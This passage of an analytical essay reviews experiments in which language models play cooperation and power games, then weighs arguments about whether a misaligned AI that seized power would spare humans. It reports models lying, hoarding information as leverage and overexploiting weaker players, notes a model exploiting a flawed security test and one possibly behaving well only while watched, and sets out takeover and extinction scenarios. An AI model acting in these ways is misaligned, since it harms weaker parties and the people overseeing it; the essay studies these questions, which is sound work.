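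A recording error also made the models look less cooperative than they were. Each model had a limited amount of text for its reasoning and answer, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used it all before answering. The software recorded these empty answers as defections, and they made up 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 moves. In the uncorrected data, cooperation across all seven models seemed to decline to 76% as the games went on, but excluding empty answers, it was still about 90% in the last five rounds.

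Affonso's study avoids both problems, because his prompts state the length of the game and he excludes answers that the software can't read. But it relies on a single style of prompt. He had planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so at scale. This matters because wording can change how a model behaves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the rules of a bluffing game in three ways. GPT-4o Mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant cases under one description and in about two-thirds under the other two, while Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in nearly 60% under all three. A result from one prompt may therefore reflect the model or only the wording, and researchers can tell which only by testing other wordings.

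Even in a perfectly run last round, when the partner can no longer respond, the experimenter still reads every move, and developers can retrain a model whose behaviour they dislike. A model that understood this could cooperate in round 10 for selfish reasons, like Bostrom's AI that behaves well while it is weak. None of these studies found signs of such a motive, but counting moves could not have distinguished it from a sincere one.

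## Language models that hold power over other agents

Affonso and others had language models play repeated games in which both players had the same moves. A model that can take whatever the others leave is in a position more like that of a powerful AI facing humans.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a human experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker for language models. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. Each round they take some money out, and whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the prompt tells the agents how many are left.

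In the version among equals, all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30. In the other versions, a boss or king moves last, as in the human experiment. A boss has the same $30 limit as the three "workers", but a king can take everything the three "peasants" leave. In one version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it.

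An agent's payoff in each round is

amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

Taking one more dollar therefore raises an agent's own payoff by 1/12 and lowers the payoffs of the other three by 3/4 in total.

Borah ran each of 11 models five times in every version, with the same model in all four roles. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
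|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
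| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the pool survived in 95% of runs among equals, 65% under a boss and 27% under a king. When the pool survived under a boss, it was often because of the limit on what the boss could take rather than the boss's restraint. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every round and its workers took about $9 each, which left $63, just enough for the pool to refill.

When GPT-5 dropped from 100% to 0%, its subordinates' behavior changed more than its leader's. The king and the boss both took about 37% of what the others had left. But peasants took more than an equal share of what the pool could replace in 64% of their moves, compared with 8% for workers. Some reasoned that the king might take whatever they left, so it was safer to take it first. Fear of the king therefore caused a lot of the damage, much as a declining state in Fearon's model attacks because of what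 its rival will be able to do later.

### Why a selfish king would hold back

In one first round, the peasants left $78 and a king played by GPT-4o Mini took $72. The king earned 24 + 1.5 = 25.5, but only $6 remained, so the pool collapsed and he earned nothing more. If he had taken $18 and left $60, the pool would have refilled. Suppose the peasants had gone on taking $42 between them each round:

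| King's policy | Round 1 | Rounds 2–11 | Round 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $72 at once | 25.5 | 0 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Take $18 each round, then all $78 in the last | 21 | 210 | 26 | 257 |

A king who cared nothing for the peasants would still have held back for 11 rounds. Knowing when the game ends doesn't change this, because he holds back to protect the pool's growth, not to keep another player's goodwill. A king who looked only one round ahead would also have held back if he had given the peasants' payoffs a weight λ above 1/9, since each dollar he took gained him 1/12 of a dollar and lost them 3/4. The collapse therefore shows both poor foresight and a lack of concern for the peasants.

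GPT-4o Mini could reason about sustainability when asked. In a separate test, Borah had six of the models choose between a sustainable strategy and taking the most at once, and each chose the sustainable one at least 92% of the time. The game's prompt may have encouraged short-term thinking, because it gave a formula for "Your Payoff This Month". The word "king" probably didn't cause the behavior, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini behaved almost exactly as before when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels.

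The king played by GPT-4o usually took $20 or less through round 11, then about $75 in round 12, the final round. In round 11 his written reasoning was to keep the pool full for the final month, but in round 12 he wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability". In the o3 runs that lasted to the end, the king also took his largest share in the final round.

By round 12 the king had no future income to protect, so a λ above 1/9 would have stopped him from taking anything. This makes round 12 a more sensitive test of concern than the last round of the New York University experiment, where cooperating with a cooperator required a λ above 0.41. If we treat the play money as real payoffs, GPT-4o failed the test. Yet two human readers had classified 90% of a sample of its kings' reasoning as "prosocial". Much of that reasoning was about keeping the pool healthy for everyone, which a selfish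 king also has reason to do until the last round.

In its last round, GPT-4o took about four times as much as human kings did, although it may have had more to take. The last round is a better comparison than the first because the people played only one round and had no later income to protect. Borah describes GPT-4o as the model closest to human kings based on its first round, in which it took an average of $17.40, compared with $18.16 for people.

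The game also differs from Olson's stationary bandit in that the bandit's subjects produce what he taxes, while this pool doubles by itself. If the king could get rid of the peasants, he could take $60 a round, leave $60 and earn 35 instead of 21. His restraint protects the pool, and the peasants benefit only because no version of the game gave him the option of removing them.

Six of the models' kings lied about the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, though the prompt explicitly allowed false announcements. Most understated it so that the peasants would take less. The power to lie increased the king's share, but the pool didn't run out significantly sooner than it did under an honest king. Not every lie was exploitative. One o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing.

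Borah ran each version only five times, which is a small sample, so 40% means two runs. Borah also used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so the five runs may amount to fewer than five independent tests. For example, all five of Gemini's runs with an ordinary king ended with the same total payoff. One model played every role in each run, so no strong model ruled over a weak one. This also makes it hard to separate the effect of a restrained king from that of cooperative peasants.

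### Unequal stakes, information and models

One side may also have much more to gain than the other. In the production game that Yao and colleagues ran, two Gemini agents kept matching each other's quantities while the difference in how much they valued each unit was small. When the difference became large, they suddenly switched to maximising their own profits.

Yao and colleagues attribute the switch to a limit on how much profit an agent will give up to match the other. If the other agent sells 3.75 units, an agent that values each unit at 15 gives up about 3.5 in profit by selling the same quantity instead of its most profitable one. At a value of 30, it gives up about 88. They don't report where the limit lies. If the pattern is general, a weaker partner could get steady cooperation as the gap widens and have little warning before it ends.

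Private information is another source of power. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists as one risk an agent that knows the other side's limits in a negotiation and sets its offers to capture as much of the gain as possible. The paper also reports an experiment in which two agents could shut out a third.

Agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on the same processor, in two stages, but there were only 20 cheap hours. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power to put C ahead of B, and C usually did the same for A. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, leaving B with $180 for a first stage that now cost $900. Charging $80 for each move made the alliance temporary, and fewer runs ended with an agent shut out.

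The agents had instructions to maximise their own profit, so a profitable alliance is unsurprising. But in some runs A calculated that it would earn the same either way, and still moved C ahead because this would destabilise its competitors "at no cost to me". An agent indifferent to B's welfare would have had no reason to prefer that option, so A seems to have treated a rival's loss as an advantage in itself.

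Models can also fare differently under identical rules. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed groups of five agents from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the mixed groups, one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. Each agent announced a move before making one. Some models treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

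Results from a game about splitting a restaurant bill suggest how a cooperative model could lose out. Each diner gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others help pay. Five Llama agents playing together usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, averaging 2.99. Five GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and got 2. A Llama agent that kept ordering the cheap dish in a group of GPT agents would help pay for their expensive ones.

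### Help that costs nothing

An agent with even a tiny concern for others should help when it loses nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and tasks that each required four pieces. An agent could request pieces from the others and send its own. The sender lost nothing by sending a piece and kept a copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

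A simple program that requested, sent and submitted everything at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives results for five of the eight models as a share of that number. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues also automated either the requests or the sending.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated, model decides what to send | Sending automated, model decides what to request |
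|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfectly when the system sent the information automatically, so it understood the task, but it did badly when it had to decide whether to help. General ability didn't predict the results across the eight models.

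Any λ above zero favours sending the information, and even at zero the instruction should have been reason enough to send it. But o3 thought it would lose something by helping. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It was mistaken, since sharing freely would have served everyone better. Whether a weaker party gets help, though, depends on how much the stronger one thinks it would lose by helping, so an agent that sees leverage everywhere could withhold help even when it would lose nothing by giving it.

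When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the maximum. This cooperation was instrumental and might stop if the payments did. The agents also needed one another's information, so the experiment doesn't show whether even Gemini 2.5 Pro would help an agent that had nothing to send back.

### Recipients who can do nothing

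In a dictator game, the recipient can't respond. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which gives models the instructions from human dictator games, notes that slight changes in a prompt can significantly affect what models decide. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave away a larger share of sums between $5 and $15 when the experimenters induced sadness, while other models responded less consistently. The students' willingness to help Elaine similarly depended on their feelings.

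In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player's strategy is a written document that every player can read. A dictator's strategy can make sharing depend on the recipient's document, and a language model works out what the dictator does. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. Always sharing was weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. But a recipient can count as a cooperator only because it might be the dictator in another pairing, so someone who could never be the dictator would have no way to qualify.

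A standard dictator game doesn't reveal weak concern for the recipient. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the recipient gets $4 for each dollar the model gives up, so giving is worthwhile if the model values a dollar for the recipient at more than 1/4 of a dollar for itself (λ > 1/4). If the recipient got $1,000 for each dollar, the game could detect a λ just above 0.001.

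None of these experiments tests whether a strong model would make so small a sacrifice to avoid removing a weaker model or a person who has nothing to offer and can't retaliate. An experimenter could adapt the king's game to test this. A strong model would play the king in a single final round, and weaker models or people would play peasants who can't take anything themselves. The king could remove the peasants for a very small gain, and the experimenter would vary that gain and the wording of the prompt. A king that spared the peasants only when the gain was tiny would be acting like an agent with weak concern for them, although, as with people, it might only be following a norm.

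## What it would cost a powerful AI to spare humans

An agent with only weak concern for others will spare them if it gains little enough by getting rid of them. How much would a superintelligence gain by getting rid of us?

### Why indifference would be enough to kill us

Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them without malice. Whatever its goals, it could pursue them better with more energy and matter, and people depend on both. It could also use living things as fuel. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning all the living things on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. People could also die as a by-product of the AI's activity. The heat and waste from very fast industrial growth could ruin the climate, and Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson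 sphere").

Many people reply that space is full of resources, so the AI could leave Earth alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that it can take both, as long as it gets more resources from Earth than it uses to take it.

The argument assumes an AI that always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky (2024) defends this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He thinks companies would replace an AI that was content with little, and that training on hard problems makes AIs tenacious. In one security test, the computer that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the target and had it print the secret text. This is good evidence of tenacity at an assigned task, but the task ended there, so it tells us little about whether such an AI would want unlimited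 energy. Yudkowsky's better point is that only one AI has to want it, just as some people, such as Elon Musk, keep working long after they have the million dollars at which many others would stop.

### The price of sunlight

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI with a Dyson sphere would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which he can easily afford but won't send.

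Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times $77. But Yudkowsky's claim was narrower than they took it to be. Arnault spends money on things he cares about, and he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of the things people might ask for at $77 each. Another reader objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, not asking for a gift. That would matter to an AI with some respect for what belongs to others, but not to an indifferent one.

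So a low price matters a great deal if the AI's λ is even slightly above zero, though it saves no one if λ is zero. The price could also be far below $77. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity runs on about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On Arnault's scale, that is less than a tenth of a cent, or a few cents if crops capture only 1% of the light.

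### The price of delay

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI that spared humans would mainly lose time. An AI that grew as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, so to spare us it would have to slow down or work around us. He guesses that this would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He says people who expect AI to develop extremely fast should expect a delay of hours or days.

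Delay is costly because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part of it that we could still influence the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars, and it keeps shrinking. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year, the figure that Matolcsi used for his bargain with a misaligned AI. These numbers give the following prices:

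| What the AI gives up | Share of everything within reach |
|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, for as long as the Sun shines | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The whole Sun | 10⁻²¹ |
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A month's delay would therefore lose the AI about 17 billion times as much as giving humans the Sun. Competition from aliens would increase the loss from delay. Ord estimates that if expanding civilisations start a billion light-years apart on average and travel at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay loses one part in 300 million. A month's delay would then lose about one part in 4 billion, still less than a billionth.

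What the AI pays also depends on what it keeps. Ryan Greenblatt compares three options in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation where he works, and gave rough delays for the first two when he discussed it with readers:

| What the AI keeps | Likely delay | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | under a year | probably under a billionth |
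| People in shelters | under a month | less than for a livable Earth |
| People as uploads (minds run on computers) | the time it takes to scan everyone | perhaps a trillionth |

An AI could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume growing, which might boil the oceans outside. If an AI wants humans to survive but chooses the way that slows its growth least, it won't necessarily leave them anything they would recognise as their lives.

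### How small a concern would be enough

By Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive would have enough for any of the three options. A billionth of the world economy is about $100,000 a year, and a trillionth is about $100.

But "a small concern" for humans could be enough to make an AI give up the solar system and still not enough to make it delay its expansion. One reader of Greenblatt's essay imagined an AI that counts each human death as −1 and the use of a star as +1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would give up the solar system to save us. The reader assumed that it would also slow down its expansion. By Ord's figures, though, each year of delay puts about 200 billion stars out of reach, so the AI would lose 8 million stars in about 20 minutes. To accept a month's delay,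 it would have to value each person more than two stars.

Another critic objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples, but spends it all on peaches. Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness to give up a tiny share of what one has, however much that turns out to be. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, since even people who judge acts mostly by their consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged might not have it. Sparing humans would take a tiny fraction of the AI's resources, but an enormous amount when measured in stars. Caring a little about humans is therefore a reason to expect the AI to spare them only if it judges the loss as a fraction of what it has.

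### When a small motive fails

Impatience has the largest effect on how much an AI would lose by sparing humans. Suppose an AI's discount factor, δ, is 0.99 a year, which would be quite patient for a person. It would then lose about one part in 1,200 of everything it values from a month's delay, or 50 million times as much as on Ord's figures. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the value would be gone by the time they had finished, and that they would be more willing to accept deals from humans.

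Competition has a similar effect. If two equal AIs double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up half the size of the other, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Both could pause together and lose almost nothing, but each would gain by continuing to grow, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a delay of a few days that hardly matters to AIs as a whole can decide which of them wins.

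An AI might also neglect to spare humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very minor aims that need very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and that such neglect is plausible but unlikely.

A small motive to spare humans won't protect them if killing them makes the takeover more likely to succeed. If a pandemic raised the AI's chance of winning by only one in a million, that gain would be 60,000 times as large as the loss from a month's delay. Christiano expects this to matter mainly for weaker AIs, which might have to carry out threats or might be unable to control humans in any other way. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could be most of humanity or almost nobody, since human coups usually kill a small share of the population and an AI might want to keep human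 allies for a while. A reader replied that coup leaders limit the killing because they want people to rule over, which an AI doesn't. That seems right for an AI whose robots can already do everything, but until then it would still need people to run the power stations.

Humans could remain a threat after they had lost. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking them apart would be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that several superintelligent police AIs for each person would need few resources compared with what it takes to feed that person, and that they could also maintain the habitat. His reply is persuasive for an AI that already controls everything, but the security has to be extremely good. A one-in-a-billion chance that humans would someday overthrow the AI would be an expected loss 60 times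 as large as the loss from the month's delay.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt has estimated numbers for all this in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and he counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. His definition of death includes changing someone into a very different person against their will, and uploading someone who would object to it on reflection.

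He begins with industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else, such as aliens, would compensate it for doing so. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for reasons such as impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance of a large motive, one that would lead the AI to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive. This would probably override most of those reasons, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs may not want to grow fast at all, which lowers the risk slightly further. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

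| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| An AI that wants to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if growth hasn't killed everyone | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. In the other three-quarters of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings total expected deaths to 50%.

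The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that the AI has some motive to spare humans, and far less on whether the delay is a week or a year. Greenblatt told readers that he gives only about a 50% chance to the AI being kind enough by itself, and that payment by others accounts for the rest. He also thinks an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare humans would kill all of them, so if no one else pays, his premises imply about a 50% chance of extinction instead of 25%. The reader who proposed the AI with a price for stars put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15%, nearly all of it from aliens, and by the same reasoning should expect extinction in at least 85% of takeovers.

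### Disagreement about the middle

The researcher John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He doubts that billions of people would die as a by-product while the rest survived, because people who saw the oceans heating up would fight. Either they would win, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until these systems fail, when deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and few kill an intermediate share. He also thinks AIs are prone to irrational behaviour and may not make decisions by counting galaxies at all.

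Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He seems to count only the first two outcomes as takeovers, since (29 + 8/2) / 37 is about 89%, which would exclude any takeover that killed hardly anyone. Greenblatt includes such takeovers, which partly explains why Greenblatt's estimate is lower, at 50%. That figure is also an average, so it doesn't imply that a takeover is likely to kill about half of humanity.

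Levin's point about fighting back is still a good one. It suggests that a motive strong enough to make an AI build shelters for people may not be strong enough to make it put up with their resistance, especially if they don't know that it intends to save them.

Others are more hopeful about survival. In 2026 William MacAskill estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the species has perhaps an 80% or greater chance of surviving past 2100. He reckons that present civilisation needs only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that humans would survive if a tiny fraction of AIs cared about them a tiny amount. This assumes that the AIs that don't care wouldn't stop the ones that do. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also treats survival without power as the likely outcome, with people living as well as fairly meagre resources allow. It places the remaining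 danger of extinction in the transition, before AIs have the technology and infrastructure that would let them spare humans at little loss to themselves.

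## Whether a small concern for humans would arise and be of the right kind

MacAskill's estimate that humanity would probably survive losing power to AI assumes that at least a few AIs would care about people a little. Paul Christiano defended much the same assumption in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares. He objected only to the claim that AIs would be so indifferent to humans that they would use people for their atoms. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

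### Christiano's argument

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and wanting them to get what they want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this.

He first claims that humans would spend well over a millionth of what they have on weaker creatures. He thinks people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, and don't kill them for arbitrarily small gains. Liking the sight of cows doesn't count as this kind of concern, since improved cow-shaped objects might satisfy that liking better. A millionth of the world economy is about $100 million a year. The ASPCA, an American animal charity, alone raises more than that, though it spends much of the money on cats and dogs.

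Christiano also argues that a mind with many varied preferences is likely to include some kindness, because each preference is another chance for it to appear. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent preferences, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 63%. But if each has only a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to 0.1%, and if all the preferences come from one source, having many hardly raises the chance.

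Christiano thinks selection would barely act against such a small motive. If one group of AIs grows a trillionth more slowly than its rivals because it spends a trillionth of its resources on humans, the rivals must double in size about a trillion times before the group is half their size. (Delaying growth by a month to spare the human habitat would set it back much more.) But the same reasoning counts against his view, because training can't reward a motive too weak to affect behaviour. Such a small concern would have to arise as a by-product of something else.

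Finally, AIs learn by imitating the writing of people, many of whom are kind, and developers then reward them for appearing kind. Some critics say kindness is unlikely because nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. Christiano replies that humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so.

Humans are only one intelligent species, but a single example can be strong evidence about how common kindness is. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one intelligent species in a million is kind, and gives a 1% chance that nearly all are. After learning that humans are kind, they should think the chance that kindness is so rare is only about 1 in 10,000.

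This reasoning would fail if we had chosen the trait because humans have it. For example, the fact that people like art is a poor reason to expect AIs to like it. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI, even an unkind one, would ask whether the AI would spare it. That seems right, but the original reasoning applies to AIs only if they form their values in roughly the way evolved species do, which Yudkowsky denies.

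### Chickens and genocide

Factory farming does not necessarily refute Christiano's first claim, because a millionth is a very low standard. A millionth of a $50,000 household income is 5 cents a year. If cage-free eggs cost 3 cents more each, a household that eats 600 eggs a year would have to pay $18 more to keep its hens out of cages, which is 360 times those 5 cents. People who refuse to pay that could still be as kind as Christiano says they are.

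One reader objected that people spend far more on harming animals than on helping them. The world spends about a trillion dollars a year on meat, roughly 10,000 times Christiano's threshold. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that farmers have bred hens that lay faster, and meat birds with breasts so large that some can't walk. Campaigners press for better treatment only because they care about chickens for reasons besides eggs and meat. An AI that had a use for humans and a little concern for them could treat them as we treat chickens. Christiano's argument is therefore most reassuring about an AI that has almost nothing to gain from people.

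Genocide is harder to reconcile with his view of humans, because the killers may gain very little. Nazi Germany used trains and guards in the middle of a war to murder people who posed no threat to it, so its λ for them was below zero. Another reader noted that Gandhi and Hitler each drew millions of followers who had started with ordinary views. He concluded that people's kindness can easily be zero towards anyone outside their own circle, and that an AI trained to imitate human minds could act like any of them under the right conditions.

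Christiano's claim about humanity's total spending may be true despite these cases, but the victims needed concern from the particular people who held power over them. Christiano thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in humans, because he sees little that an AI would gain from it in training. Someone replying to him suggested that AIs could learn spite by competing with one another, or from a developer's attempt to teach them justice.

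### Accidents of evolution

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depends on details of our history that AIs won't share. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, he suggests that human brains already modelled other people by mirroring their feelings, so evolution needed only a small change to make us care about those feelings. Sympathy could help relatives first, then allies who traded favours. An abstract desire for relatives to get what they want might have been a neater design, but it would have required evolution to build in a definition of "wanting".

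*Human Values Are Contingent*, in the book's supplement, imagines aliens who can tell that a neighbour shares only 12.5% of their genes. Such aliens might base their alliances on genetic data or explicit understandings, and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone. According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky also mentions religion, belief in objective morality, and how soon evolution stopped shaping humans after they became intelligent. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none.

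Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. Suppose there were ten such accidents, each with an even chance of happening in any species. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 is kind. But if any one of them can produce a little kindness, only one species in 1,024 has none. He thinks each of Yudkowsky's causes seems able to produce a little kindness on its own, so naming more of them makes humans look less exceptional.

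This is a strong reply about aliens, and at least one reader raised his estimate for them because of it. It is weaker for AIs, because they could lack many of the causes at once. An AI has no relatives, and it may be able to track favours exactly. Christiano answers that AIs have causes of their own, including imitation of kind people and an environment in which kindness to humans is rewarded.

Yudkowsky usually replies that evolution gave people desires that once led to good food and children, but later led them to invent ice cream and condoms. An AI rewarded for kindness might likewise want something that went along with kindness only during training. Christiano points out that human kindness outlasted the circumstances that produced it, so the same argument would have wrongly predicted that we would lose it. He accepts that differences between humans and AIs could lower the chance of kindness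 to 50%, or somewhat less, but not to near zero.

Some people go further and argue that empathy arises by default in minds built roughly like a mammal's. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes one version of this argument, in which a brain that learns to predict its own rewards responds similarly to what happens to others. If this were right, evolution would often have had to reduce empathy, for example towards rivals. One difficulty with this version is that a brain that keeps learning should soon discover that a stranger's burnt hand causes it no pain.

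### Training that continues

Christiano finds one argument against AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were much less intelligent than we are, and it might have removed our kindness if it had kept optimising us once we reached our current intelligence. Developers, however, keep training AIs as they become more capable. Christiano grants that training an AI for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability would stop it being kind.

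Such cases are more common in some kinds of work than in others. A model that answers questions loses little by being kind to the person asking. A model that learns to negotiate, win customers or break into computers might score better if it ignored the interests of weaker parties.

Even then, training might not remove every trace of concern. Suppose that, in every training case, mistreating a weaker party gains the AI at least 1 for every 100 that the other party loses. A λ above 0.01 would sometimes lower the AI's score, so training would push λ down to that level. Below 0.01, the AI would always act as if it were indifferent, so lowering λ further wouldn't improve its score. The remaining concern could still be far larger than a trillionth. But it could disappear by accident, since training can change motives that it doesn't reward or punish.

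Much of this disagreement comes from two different views of what a misaligned AI would be like. If its goals are a distorted version of what its trainers wanted, they could easily still include some concern for people. But if its goals are unrelated to what the trainers wanted, and it behaves well only because it understands what they want to see, its kind behaviour is no evidence of concern.

### Caring in the wrong way

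Soares also objects that, even if AIs did turn out to care about weak agents, most of the many ways to satisfy those agents' preferences would turn out badly. An AI that wants to give a baby what it wants, for example, has to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares agrees that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. He prefers the word *pseudokindness* for what Christiano describes, because "kindness" suggests too much.

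Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), from the same supplement. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

| What the AI cares about | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Granting any human wish that fits its budget | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Satisfying all the desires people seem to have | It satisfies spite and vengeance as well as love |
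| Governing people by the values of the 2020s | Humanity can't outgrow them, even after tens of thousands of years |
| The welfare of all living things, counted almost equally | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
| Preserving human minds with little physical matter | It digitises everyone, and whoever first masters the new environment rules forever |

Doing exactly what the weaker party wants isn't always enough either. Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts, instead of looking after them in the human sense. In one of his stories, these humans fail to contain a disease they could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world.

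People survive in most of the table's rows, at least for a while. So the objection is a better argument against a good future than for extinction, and it was extinction that Christiano was disputing. One reader added that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep preference that almost any AI trying to satisfy human desires would notice it. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's reasoning plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000, but wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

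### When something better is close by

Soares's stronger argument for expecting extinction is that a small budget for humans doesn't help them if the AI can spend it on something it likes better. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help them develop into beings who understood friendship.

Suppose an AI sets aside a trillionth of its resources for contented minds, enough to run all 8 billion people as uploads. It scores contentment from 0 to 1. People average 0.6, because they grieve, quarrel and get bored. A mind of the AI's own design scores 1 and needs a thousandth as much computing power as an uploaded person.

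| How the AI spends the trillionth | Minds | Total contentment |
|---|---|---|
| Only on existing people | 8 billion people | 4.8 billion |
| Half on people, half on designed minds | 4 billion people and 4 trillion designed minds | about 4 trillion |
| Only on designed minds | 8 trillion designed minds | 8 trillion |

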